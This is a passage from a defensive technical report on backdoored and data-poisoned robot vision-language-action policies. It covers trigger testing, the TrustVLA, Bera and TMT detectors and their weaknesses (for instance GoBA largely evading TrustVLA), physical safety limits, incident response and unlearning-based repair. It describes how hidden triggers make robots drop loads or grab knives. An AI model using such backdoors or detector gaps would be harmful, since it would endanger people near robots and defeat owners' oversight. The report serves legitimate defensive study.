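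Clean policies fail these tests too. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that modest changes, especially to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position, could cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found that small changes to an object's shape could cause severe failures that standard tests missed. A failure from an unusual starting position is therefore weak evidence of State Backdoor, which uses such a position as its trigger.

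Changes in wording may be easier to interpret. The models in *LIBERO-Plus* were largely insensitive to rewording and often ignored the instruction completely. If a policy ignores most rewording but fails whenever one particular word appears, that word may be a trigger. The failures don't prove it, because the strange word in Bühler and Schutera's test also made their clean policy worse.

To check for a backdoor in the base model, the owner could fine-tune an unrelated base model on the same episodes and put both policies through the same tests. If both fail when the camera moves, they are probably just fragile. If only one fails whenever a blue mug is on the table, its base model may contain a backdoor. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the fine-tuning episodes, because both policies would have learned it.

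Testing many candidates a few times each is more efficient than testing a few candidates many times. Suppose a policy normally succeeds in 95% of trials and the owner wants to test 200 objects:

- One trial with each object produces about ten ordinary failures.
- Two more trials with each of those ten bring the total to about 220 trials.
- The chance that any harmless object fails all three times is only about 2.5%.
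- A trigger that works 95% of the time fails all three times in about 86% of searches.

At 30 seconds per trial, this takes just under two hours, plus the time to reset the scene. It works much less well with a policy like Bühler and Schutera's, which succeeded only half the time, because the robot would fail all three trials with about 25 harmless objects. The calculation also assumes that harmless objects don't distract the robot, which is optimistic for fragile policies.

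The bigger limitation is that the test can only find a trigger that is among the 200 candidates. The best candidates are things the robot will encounter, such as objects in the room, phrases its users say and its starting positions. Testing these should find a trigger that the owner might activate by accident, but not an unusual object that an attacker plans to bring. Triggers that combine two conditions are even harder to find, since 200 objects and 200 phrases make 40,000 combinations.

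Owners can test more combinations by running the policy on recorded images with the robot unplugged. They add a word to the instruction or paste an object into the images, then check whether the policy's actions change sharply. But a policy can look normal in this test and still fail on the real arm, as Bühler and Schutera's policy did after training on one poisoned episode.

World models let owners test a policy in dangerous scenes without a real robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes adding hazards or people to an image and generating a video of what the robot would do. In one video, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a red block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. These were safety failures rather than backdoors, but owners could also use edited scenes to test objects they suspect are triggers. They should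 repeat any important result on a real arm, since a world model can generate physically impossible movements.

### How TrustVLA finds and repaints a trigger

No test can cover every possible trigger, so some researchers monitor the policy while the robot works. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that tries to remove the trigger from the camera image before the policy chooses its next actions. The defence requires neither retraining the policy nor an example of the trigger.

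OpenVLA divides a camera image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches. It represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, and processes the tokens in a series of layers. At each layer, TrustVLA estimates how uncertain the model is about each token:

uncertainty = V ÷ (E + 2V)

V is the number of possible outputs in the model's vocabulary, and E is the total evidence the token provides for them. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 0.5. If E is eight times V, the uncertainty falls to 0.1.

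In a normal scene, uncertainty varies across the image. Fu and colleagues found that BadVLA and INFUSE triggers made it nearly uniform in the later layers, while the first layer showed unusually large variation. They attribute this to the trigger adding the same strong evidence to every token, which masks the differences between parts of the scene.

TrustVLA uses this pattern in three steps:

1. **Detect.** It combines five measurements of uncertainty and evidence into one score. If the score is higher than a limit set from clean runs, TrustVLA treats the image as suspicious.
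2. **Locate.** It looks for patches that receive much more attention in the later layers than in the model as a whole. It temporarily masks small groups of these patches and recalculates the score. A group counts as the likely trigger only if masking it brings the score back to normal. The group can cover at most 16 of the 256 patches, or about 6% of the picture.
3. **Repaint.** It fills in the chosen region to match its surroundings and gives the new image to the policy. If no small region restores the score, TrustVLA reports a problem instead of repainting.

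The second step avoids the common mistake of treating attention alone as evidence of a trigger, since a policy should also attend to the cup it has to pick up. In a separate test on BadVLA, repainting the patches selected by attention alone restored the task in an average of 74.0% of triggered runs, compared with 88.4% for the full method.

### How well TrustVLA worked

Fu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with 500 runs per group with the trigger and 500 without it. They defined attack success as the share of normal success lost when the trigger appeared:

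attack success = (success without trigger − success with trigger) ÷ success without trigger

| Defence | Attack success, BadVLA | Attack success, INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression of the image | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise added to the image | 100% | 100% |
| Weight auditing | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

Weight auditing resets the 20% of modules that differ most from a clean base model, so it requires a trustworthy copy of that model. Compressing an input image or adding noise to it changes the whole image slightly, but the policy could still respond to the trigger.

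TrustVLA detected BadVLA's trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 runs and INFUSE's in all 2,000, with no false alarms in the clean runs. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from the steps after detection. When Fu and colleagues gave the software the exact location of BadVLA's trigger, the success rate after repainting rose from 90.2% to 96.1%. Even with the exact location, repainting can damage part of the scene that the robot needs to see.

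The results on a real arm were less impressive. Fu and colleagues put a BadVLA backdoor in π0.5, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. The table shows how many of 30 runs succeeded.

| Condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Blocks onto a plate and stacked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean policy | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored policy, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored policy, trigger, no defence | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored policy, trigger, TrustVLA | 15 | 24 |

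TrustVLA cut attack success on the strawberry task to 11.8% by the paper's formula, which compares the robot's 15 successes with the trigger to its 17 without it. But the robot still failed half its runs with the trigger. The formula ignores the fall from 26 successes to 17, which the backdoor seems to have caused even without the trigger. An owner with a clean policy for comparison might have noticed that fall in an acceptance test.

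TrustVLA is fast enough for many robots. On clean runs, its checks took an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds each time the policy chose actions, compared with more than 100 milliseconds for the policy itself. When it also had to find and repaint a trigger, the average rose to between 16 and 50 milliseconds.

### Rebuilding suspicious parts of the image

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defence called Bera, which also repaints the image. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent evidence that the approach works.

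Bera is based on a similar observation about attention. In the model's early layers, clean and triggered images produced similar patterns. In the later layers, attention moved from the object the robot should handle to the trigger. Bera works as follows:

1. It collects image tokens from about a fifth of the clean, successful runs and calculates their average and how they normally vary.
2. For each new image, it measures how far each token b is from the average μ, using distance = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ). Σ describes the normal variation, so a difference counts for more if clean tokens rarely vary in that direction.
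3. It groups the tokens by the attention they receive in the middle and later layers and selects the group with the most. A token is suspicious only if it belongs to that group and is also unusually far from the average.
4. It hides the suspicious patches. A separate model redraws them from the rest of the picture, and the policy uses the new image.

The main tests used a checkerboard picture that filled 10% of the camera's view, with 30% of the training data poisoned. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the robot performed the attacker's unsafe action, such as hitting a teddy bear. They tested two models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, on four real-robot tasks. Attack success fell from 90–97% to 3–13%, while clean success fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

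There were only 30 trials per task, so 3.3% means a single successful attack, and the true rate could be as high as 17%. Preventing the unsafe action didn't always let the robot complete its original task. With DexGraspVLA, the attack succeeded in about 8% of triggered trials on average, but the robot completed its original task in only 74%.

Bera did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene. This is discouraging because an attacker who wants to avoid notice would probably choose an ordinary object over a large checkerboard.

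### How TMT detects unusual processing

TMT, from October 2026, tries to recognise triggered behaviour without locating the trigger. It trains two small networks on clean runs of the policy to be monitored. It outputs an alarm, so someone has to decide whether the robot should stop.

The first network learns what the policy's input tokens normally look like, given the tokens from the previous time the policy chose actions. During training, it receives real tokens mixed with random noise and estimates the noise minus the tokens. When TMT gives it tokens X with no noise, the best estimate is −X, because the noise averages to zero. TMT adds the network's estimate to X and measures the size of the result, which should be small for familiar tokens and large for unfamiliar ones.

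The second network learns how the tokens normally change from one layer to the next. TMT compares the network's prediction with the actual change and averages the largest errors. A trigger that barely alters the input may still change how the policy processes it.

TMT raises an alarm if either network's score goes over its limit. The limits come from clean runs that weren't part of the training.

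The main test used a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's long, multi-step tasks. *TMT* reports results for networks trained on three tasks and tested on others, and for networks trained on every task. A clean run with at least one alarm counts as a false alarm.

| Attack | New tasks: detected | New tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: detected | Familiar tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
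| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 1.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.25% |

TMT's detection rates for new tasks are for a robot that has already encountered the trigger at least once. This is because TMT's second network can compare many pairs of layers, and TMT has to find out which pair best reveals the backdoor. It does so after an incident on a familiar task, when the first network flags a run and the second confirms that something is wrong.

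Without that incident, the owner would have to rely on the first network alone. It detected only 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs on new tasks, but at least 95% of runs for every attack on familiar tasks, so an owner whose robot does a fixed set of jobs should record clean runs of all of them.

TMT also worked in a small test with π0.5 on a real arm. The robot was told to put a carrot in a pot, but when an eggplant was in view, GoBA's backdoor made it pick up a knife. TMT detected every triggered run across two new tasks and raised no false alarms, but with about 60 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. A much simpler method, which checks only whether the robot's joint states look familiar, did equally well.

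### How older detectors and TrustVLA compared

*TMT* also adapted four detectors that other researchers had designed for image or language models. STRIP and TeCo alter the input and measure how the model's output changes. DeDe reconstructs the image and measures the error, while DUP-MS checks for unusual statistics inside the model. The table shows the share of triggered runs each detector caught on new tasks, followed by its false-alarm rate.

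| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| TeCo | 0.6% / 7.7% | 5.7% / 0.9% | 6.0% / 1.6% |
| DeDe | 0.6% / 3.4% | 2.0% / 6.9% | 0% / 0% |
| DUP-MS | 0% / 0.3% | 4.9% / 0% | 1.6% / 2.0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |

The older detectors did better on familiar tasks, where STRIP, for example, caught 80.4% of GoBA runs with 3% false alarms. But STRIP and TeCo run the policy several times for each image, which was too slow for the real arm.

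On new tasks, STRIP scored GoBA runs higher than clean runs in 94% of random comparisons but caught only 4% of the GoBA runs, because the limit set from clean runs was too high for those tasks. A good overall score can therefore mislead, and it is more useful to compare detectors by how many attacks each one catches at a limit the owner could actually have set.

TrustVLA's failure against GoBA is more worrying than its failure against DropVLA. TrustVLA is meant only for visual triggers, and DropVLA's trigger in this test combined a red dot with the word "carefully". GoBA's trigger is a physical object in one part of the picture, which is the sort of trigger TrustVLA should handle, but TrustVLA detected only 18.6% of GoBA runs even with clean examples from every task.

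A likely explanation is that TrustVLA detects a pattern that BadVLA and INFUSE produce but GoBA doesn't. BadVLA deliberately makes triggered images look very different from clean ones inside the model, so it should be relatively easy to detect. GoBA trains the robot to do a coherent task, and the model's internal processing may look much more normal. A detector's success against BadVLA alone is therefore weak evidence that it would catch other backdoors.

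This comparison may favour TMT, because TMT's developers adapted the competing methods themselves and say they made the comparison after the original experiments. An independent group would need to repeat it. Syeda and Elmahallawy also found that newer attacks evaded some detectors but not others.

### What each defence needs

All three defences need access to the policy's internal calculations. Owners have this access if they run an open model on their own computer, but probably not if they use a company's service that returns only the robot's actions.

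| Defence | Clean data | Triggers it is meant for | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustVLA | A small set of runs in the robot's normal setting | A small region of the image | Repaints the region, or reports a problem |
| Bera | Successful runs, and images to train the redrawing model | A small region of the image | Redraws suspicious patches |
| TMT | Runs of as many of the robot's tasks as possible | No particular kind, but tests used only triggers with a visual part | Raises an alarm |

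Calibration runs are clean only if no trigger is present, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't guarantee. If the trigger is a mug that always stands on the workbench, it will appear in the runs, and the detector may treat the backdoored behaviour as normal. Owners can reduce this risk by recording the runs in an almost empty workspace and adding everyday objects later, but the detector may then raise false alarms when those objects appear.

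More calibration data reduces false alarms. In a test on stored measurements, Fu and colleagues found that TrustVLA's score wrongly flagged 17.2% of clean samples when they set the threshold from five clean examples, and 2.5% when they used 40. It caught every triggered sample in both cases. These figures don't translate directly into false alarms per run, but they suggest five examples are too few.

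TrustVLA and Bera can't repaint a trigger that isn't in the image, such as the trigger word in Bühler and Schutera or the arm's starting position in State Backdoor. TMT might detect such a trigger because it also monitors how the policy processes its inputs, but its main tests didn't include a trigger made only of words or an arm position. None of the three papers tests SmolVLA, so hobbyists who use it would have to adapt the software and measure its performance themselves.

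### How many needless stops to expect

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a paper can be a nuisance in daily use. The table applies TMT's false-alarm rates from LIBERO to a hypothetical robot that does 200 runs a day and stops at every alarm.

| Policy monitored | False alarms on new tasks | Needless stops a day |
|---|---|---|
| Contains GoBA's backdoor | 8.57% | About 17 |
| Contains BadVLA's backdoor | 0.57% | About 1 |
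| Contains DropVLA's backdoor | 0% | None in the test, but up to 2 is plausible |

The rates differ because each attack produced a different policy, with its own clean runs and its own detector. An owner doesn't know which backdoor the policy has, if any, so they have to measure the rate on the robot itself. A few hundred ordinary runs would be enough to distinguish a rate of 8.57% from one of 0.57%.

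At five minutes per stop, 17 stops would take up almost an hour and a half each day. If the trigger appeared once a month, the owner would get about 514 false alarms a month and at most one real one. People would soon start restarting the robot without checking why it had stopped. Recording clean runs of every task would greatly reduce the false alarms, since TMT's false-alarm rate on familiar tasks was between 0.6% and 1.6%, or one to three stops a day.

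Some owners could respond to an alarm by slowing the robot and saving the video to inspect later. This is less disruptive than stopping the robot, but it lets a triggered policy keep moving it. The right choice depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. A robot sorting bricks can stop immediately, while one carrying a pan of hot water needs a safe way to put it down.

Alarms can also come too late. TMT detected DropVLA an average of 5.7 policy calls after the trigger appeared. On an arm that finishes a 50-action chunk between calls, as SmolVLA did in its real-arm tests, that delay would be more than nine seconds. DropVLA opens the gripper almost at once, so the robot would drop its load long before the alarm.

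### Safety limits that don't depend on the policy

Physical limits on a robot protect people whether or not anyone detects a backdoor in its policy. They also protect against the policy's ordinary mistakes, which are far more common today than any known attack.

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself and includes requirements for emergency stops, speed monitoring, and limits on movement, power and force. Part 2 covers the robot as installed for a particular job. The revision added cybersecurity requirements to both parts.

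Part 2 includes two measures that are especially useful for robots that work close to people. One monitors the distance between a person and the robot, and the other limits the robot's power and force. The standard also sets biomechanical limits, which define how much force and pressure a collision may put on a person, as the sensor company SICK explains in *More safety for humans and machines*.

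A robot installation can be unsafe even if the arm itself is safe. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the identical British edition of Part 2, includes the task program and the objects the robot handles in its definition of a robot application. Only the whole application can be judged safe for working with people. This suggests that a company should repeat its risk assessment when it installs a newly downloaded policy, even if the arm is the same.

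The table shows what these limits could do against the attacks in this report.

| Triggered behaviour | What physical limits can prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moves off course (BadVLA) | Fast or forceful collisions, and movement outside the workspace | The arm knocks over objects within reach |
| Gripper opens (DropVLA) | Very little | The robot drops a knife or a hot drink |
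| Robot moves the wrong object (GoBA) | Access to objects outside the workspace | The robot picks up anything dangerous within reach |
| Small errors build up (SilentDrift) | Movement outside the workspace | The robot puts an object slightly in the wrong place |

Force limits are least reliable when the robot is holding a dangerous object. A push that would be harmless from a rubber gripper could cause a serious cut from a knife. BSI similarly contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of tissues.

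An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the problem and reaching the button in time. It can limit the damage when an arm slowly moves off course, but it can't undo a dropped load. Owners should test what happens when the button is pressed, because cutting the power to an arm without brakes may make it fall onto whatever is underneath.

ISO 10218 doesn't cover the hobbyist's brick-placing arm. The standard excludes household consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and medical robots. It also excludes the hazards that arise when an arm moves around on a mobile platform. Hobbyists can still copy the basic measures, but they may buy a small arm that nobody has checked against the standard.

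A speed limit is easy to add in software between the policy and the motors. If the software lets a joint turn by at most two degrees per action, and the robot carries out 30 actions a second, the joint can turn at no more than 60 degrees a second. That joint alone can then move a gripper 30 centimetres away at no more than about 31 centimetres a second. Several joints turning together can move the gripper faster, so the owner should measure the gripper's speed as well.

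A software limit stops a bad policy, but hostile code on the same computer could switch the limit off. Fixed limits in the motor controller are safer if the computer can't change them. Clamping the arm to a table where it can't reach people's faces requires no software. Keeping knives, hot liquids and fragile objects out of its reach also protects against GoBA, in which the backdoored robot could pick up a knife only because there was one on the table.

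## Responding when poisoned data or a backdoored model is found

Speed limits and a clear workspace protect the people near one robot, but a poisoned dataset or backdoored base model may already have reached many other owners. Whoever discovers the problem needs to make their own robots safe, then help those owners check whether they are affected. There is no known real case, so this advice draws on general guidance for AI incidents, the Hub's tools and a few studies of repair.

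### The order of work

The following steps adapt the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wrote for AI systems in general.

1. Stop every robot that may be running an affected policy. Going back to an older policy is safe only if it predates the bad data. If someone may have stolen an account, revoke its access tokens too.
2. Save the exact revisions of the dataset and weights, along with their hashes, the training settings and any video of the robot misbehaving. Do this before reporting anything, because the uploader can delete the repository.
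3. Find the policies that people trained on the bad dataset or adapted from the bad model.
4. Tell the host and the users of those policies.
5. Retrain or repair each policy, and test it before the robot goes back to work. If anyone has identified the trigger, test with and without it.

The saved copy should be kept on an offline drive so that no training script can load it. The owner also has to delete the bad revision from every machine used for training, or LeRobot may load the local copy without warning on the next run.

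The third step is quick for an organisation that already keeps a list of its models and datasets. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends preparing this list in advance and deciding then who can take a model offline. Otherwise, a company could still be making that decision while an affected robot arm is moving on its production line.

### Reporting a repository and getting it removed

Anyone can report a Hugging Face Hub repository from the menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the form asks for a description and a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a repository that doesn't work, or "other"), and submitting it opens a public discussion. Poisoning probably fits best under "other".

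A public report warns other users immediately, but it also alerts the attacker. If it describes the trigger, any reader could learn how to activate the backdoor in robots that still run the policy. A sensible first report would therefore give the affected revision and the hashes of the bad files, and ask people to stop using them. The reporter can send details of the trigger privately to Hugging Face and to known users. The report should also state only what the evidence shows and not accuse the uploader, who may have had a faulty sensor or a stolen account.

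Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub* explains that programs can read these reports too. A curator who pools hundreds of source datasets could run a nightly script to check them all for new reports.

Hugging Face can remove or disable content and suspend accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ConductAtlas' summary of the company's rules. It can also act case by case against machine-learning content outside its listed categories, which might be how it would handle a poisoned dataset. But ConductAtlas notes that the clause allowing this gives no criteria or process, so someone who reports a dataset can't predict whether Hugging Face will remove it or how long that will take.

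Removing a poisoned dataset or model stops new downloads from that address, but it doesn't affect copies on users' computers, conversions under other names, or policies already trained from it. Users can also re-upload removed files elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people in 2025, its users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, often under names such as "Test model".

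Those users were deliberately saving the models, whereas most people with a copy of a poisoned robot dataset would be glad to delete it. Still, the reporter found the re-uploaded models using a list of the deleted ones that included their hashes. Publishing the hashes of poisoned files would likewise let people find exact copies under any name. It wouldn't help them find converted datasets or fine-tuned models, which have new hashes.

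### Finding derived models

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that a model's page on the Hub can name its base model and training datasets, and that users can filter models by either. Filtering by the poisoned dataset or backdoored model therefore gives a first list of affected models. A publisher who repairs a model can also link the old page to the new version, but this doesn't change copies already downloaded.

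The list will be incomplete because publishers fill in these fields themselves. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on the Hub have a named parent. In Hugging Face's examples, the fields also give only a repository's name, so an investigator can't tell whether a publisher used the poisoned revision or an earlier clean one.

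Searching written descriptions can help identify models derived from a compromised one. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program searched the descriptions of 2,055 derived models for model names and found the correct base model for 54.3% of them, without using the base-model field. For models with no description, an investigator can compare the weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports reconstructing the family relationships of more than 500 models this way. Neither method would find a policy that its owner never uploaded, such as one running in a factory, so that owner has to learn about the problem from a public notice.

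### Retraining and editing

Retraining without the poisoned episodes removes their influence completely if the curator has found all of them and training starts from clean weights. Editing the existing policy usually takes much less computation. Many editing methods come from machine unlearning, the study of how to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

The main weakness of retraining is that any poison the curator missed goes back into the new model. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) tested this by identifying only part of the poison. By their measure, full retraining undid 40.68% of the damage, compared with 93.72% for their own editing method and 83.41% for an older method, SSD. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), retraining also did poorly when the researchers had identified 80% or less of the poison, even though only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

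Editing can work better in this situation because it may weaken the trigger's overall effect, including any contribution from undiscovered examples. But its results vary widely. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, using every poisoned example, and none could undo all the types of poisoning tested. Results were better in *MUBox* (2025), where most methods neutralised a backdoor in a small image classifier without much loss of accuracy, although five did not.

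*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* describes OrthoPurify, a repair for image-and-text models that doesn't require the poisoned examples or the trigger. OrthoPurify subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and breaks the difference into its main directions of change. It then trains the original model for a few steps on clean examples and removes any direction in the difference that is more than 50 degrees away from the directions this clean training produces. In tests on LLaVA, most directions were within 30 degrees of clean training, while the one carrying the backdoor was more than 70 degrees away.

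If this method also works on robot policies, it would suit an owner who trusts the base model but suspects a fine-tuned version. It wouldn't help if the base model already had the backdoor, because the comparison would start from backdoored weights.

### Removing bad demonstrations from a robot policy

The most informative test on real robots is in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 130 episodes of an arm moving a cup, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place and knock it over. They trained two policies on all 130 episodes, ACT from scratch and an adapted version of π0.5, and then tried to remove the influence of the 30 faulty ones.

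Their most successful edit, called redirect, works on the moments when a bad episode starts to depart from the good ones. It finds good episodes in similar situations and trains the policy toward their actions. Another edit, gradient ascent, trains the policy to predict the bad episodes less accurately. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 good episodes. The table shows how many of 20 trials succeeded.

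| Treatment | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning on good episodes | 9 | 18 |
| Redirect | 18 | 17 |
| Retraining without the bad episodes | 20 | 19 |

Redirect almost matched retraining in these trials, but the edited policy still showed signs of having learned from the bad episodes. A policy usually predicts the actions in its training episodes better than those in similar episodes it has never seen, so Li and colleagues tested whether this difference could separate the 30 bad episodes from ten unseen ones. It separated them perfectly with the unedited ACT policy, and still did after the redirect edit. With retrained policies, the test ranked a random bad episode above a random unseen one only 64% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

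Li and colleagues then retrained ACT 19 times with different random choices to see how much honestly retrained policies differ from one another. They compared each edited policy with this group, using its actions and the signs it showed of the removed episodes. Every edited policy was further from the group than any of the 19 retrained ones. The policy from the redirect edit that succeeded in 18 trials was more than five times as far from the group as the furthest retrained policy.

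Li and colleagues compared 14 editing methods on one simulated task, and only redirect raised the robot's success rate. SSD, which did well in Schoepf and Foster's tests, made the robot far worse at the task. Another method removed nearly all signs of the bad episodes but left a policy that could no longer do the task. An owner therefore has to test an edited policy on a robot or in a simulator before trusting any score for how well it has "forgotten" the bad episodes.

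### What this means for a hidden backdoor

Li and colleagues tested policies that knocked the cup over in most ordinary trials, so anyone could see whether a repair had worked. They didn't test a backdoored policy, which could look the same in ordinary trials before and after a repair.

The signs of the bad episodes that remained after redirect show that good behaviour in trials is weak evidence that an edit has removed what the policy learned. They don't prove that a backdoor would survive redirect. The edit changed the policy's response to only about 9% of the frames in those episodes, and in those frames the signs fell to about the level of a retrained policy. Much of the rest may have been harmless.

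Redirect might not be usable on some backdoors, because it needs bad episodes that start out like good ones. In a simulated task where episodes were wrong from the start, only 3.65% of the frames were suitable. This was below the researchers' 5% minimum, so they didn't try the edit. Poisoned episodes that contain a trigger from the first frame could cause the same problem.

The poisoned episodes contain the trigger, so a curator who has found them can look for a word, object or arm position that they share and that clean episodes lack. The curator can then use it to test for the backdoor directly. These tests should cover many starting positions, because the unedited π0.5 policy in Li and colleagues' study succeeded from two of the 20 cup positions.

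### How TMT's repair works

Once the owner knows the trigger, they can use the repair method in *TMT*, which is separate from TMT's detector. The method doesn't require a clean copy of the model or the original training data. It relies on the backdoored policy behaving normally when the trigger is absent.

The method uses two copies of the policy, a fixed teacher and a student that learns, and two scenes that are identical except for the trigger. The teacher chooses actions based on the scene without the trigger, and the simulator carries them out in both scenes. The student learns to produce the teacher's actions in either scene. The table shows how often the original task succeeded in LIBERO's long, multi-step tasks.

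| Attack | Before: no trigger | Before: trigger | After: no trigger | After: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

These results are much better than those from clean fine-tuning against INFUSE, probably because the student practises with the trigger in view. But *TMT* describes them as preliminary, and they come only from simulation. Creating matching scenes with a real arm would be harder, since a cup that slips in one scene may not slip in the other.

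The repair also targets only the trigger in the paired scenes. If the policy had a second backdoor with a different trigger, the student would start with it and might keep it. The method is therefore most useful for a downloaded base model whose training data nobody will release, once someone has identified the trigger.

### One bad contributor and three derived models

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 episodes from 100 contributors, and a reviewer finds that 12 of one contributor's 60 episodes are poisoned. The tests of incomplete removal suggest that deleting only those 12 would be a mistake, because the reviewer may have missed others. Deleting all 60 would remove only 0.6% of the data. The curator should also search the rest of the pool for the same trigger, in case the attacker used several accounts.

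Three public policies name the pool in their descriptions. What their owners can do depends on their provenance records.

| Policy | What its owner recorded | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A, trained on the pool | Pool revision, starting weights, training software and settings | Retrain from the same starting weights without the 60 episodes |
| B, adapted from A | Revision of A, and the 200 episodes used for fine-tuning | Wait for the new A, then repeat the fine-tuning |
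| C, trained on the pool | Only the pool's name | Withdraw it, unless its upload date shows that it predates the contributor |

Exact removal is possible for policy A only if the curator kept a list linking each pooled episode to its source. Without that list, the curator might not be able to find the 60 episodes in the pool's shared files. After deleting them, the curator has to recalculate the pool's statistics and publish a new revision so that A's owner doesn't accidentally train on the old one.

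It is safer for B's owner to fine-tune the new A on their 200 clean episodes than to fine-tune the existing model for longer, because the INFUSE tests showed that a backdoor can survive further fine-tuning on clean data. If the owner has lost those episodes, they could record new ones, or try TMT's repair in a simulator, using the trigger from the 12 poisoned episodes.

C's owner may have used a revision from before the bad contributor joined, in which case the policy doesn't need repair. A recorded commit hash would have quickly shown which revision the owner used. Without a hash, or an upload date early enough to rule out the bad data, the owner has to assume the policy was trained on that data and train a replacement on the cleaned pool.

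## Deciding between open and closed sources of robot data

A company could avoid strangers' uploads by buying its robot policy from a vendor that keeps its training data private, but it couldn't inspect that data, and some private datasets have far more contributors than the public ones. No study appears to have compared how much poisoned data open and closed robot datasets contain, so buyers have to rely on indirect evidence.

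"Open" and "closed" usually describe who can read the data, which doesn't settle who can add to it:

| | Fewer, known contributors | Many contributors |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone can inspect the data** | Open X-Embodiment, from 34 laboratories | Community version 3, from 235 Hub accounts |
| **Only the company can inspect it** | Recordings by a company's own staff | Figure's video app, with 44,000 weekly users |

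### Who records data for closed models

Physical Intelligence built its first models largely on its own recordings. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer, the company had about 10,000 hours of successful episodes after six months, compared with roughly 3,800 hours in Open X-Embodiment. Its later model π0.7 draws on many more sources: demonstrations recorded in the company's own rooms and in homes, runs by earlier models, corrections people made while a robot was working, videos of people doing tasks, and open robot datasets (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*).

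People also label this data by giving episodes a quality score from 1 to 5 and marking the robot's mistakes. When π0.7 runs, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes, so the model can learn from failures without copying them. In one comparison, it did worse on every task when trained without these labels. But someone who could edit the labels might give a harmful episode a 5 without changing its video or actions.

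The humanoid robot maker Figure hires people to wear sensors and record their movements. The job starts as a one-month contract, according to the advert *Helix Data Creator*. A worker who recorded four usable hours a day for 20 days would produce 80 hours of data. Figure's original Helix model used roughly 500 hours of demonstrations, according to The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*, so one such worker could supply 16% of a dataset that size.

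Figure's newer sources are much larger. Its *Project Go-Big* describes recording people in buildings owned by the property company Brookfield, which has more than 100,000 homes. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to upload videos of themselves doing tasks. In four months, users uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million, just under a dollar per video.

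Generalist AI trained the base model for GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of data from devices worn by people, and no robot data. The model then needed about one hour of robot data for each task. A curator could easily watch that hour, but watching the pre-training data would take one person 57 years without a break.

Some companies buy data from vendors. Levin (2025) says in *Expanding Our Data Engine for Physical AI* that Scale AI supplies or labels data for Physical Intelligence, Generalist AI and the robot maker Cobot. Scale had completed more than 100,000 hours of production at its San Francisco laboratory and used contributors around the world. An intruder at one such vendor might therefore affect several companies' models.

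Google DeepMind discloses much less in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), its public description of the model. The document lists the training data only as images, text, and robot sensor and action data. It mentions filters for duplicates, safety and quality, but not who recorded the data or how much there was.

### How open and closed sources compare

| Question | Open data and models | Closed pipelines |
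|---|---|---|
| Who can change the data? | Uploaders, curators and the host | Staff, contractors, vendors and sometimes app users |
| Who can inspect it? | Anyone, if the publisher releases all of it | The company and anyone it admits |
| What can an attacker learn beforehand? | Often the data, weights and software | Published details and leaks, or much more if the attacker is an insider |
| How many robots can one corruption reach? | Anything from none to every user of a popular base model | Possibly every robot on the vendor's current version |
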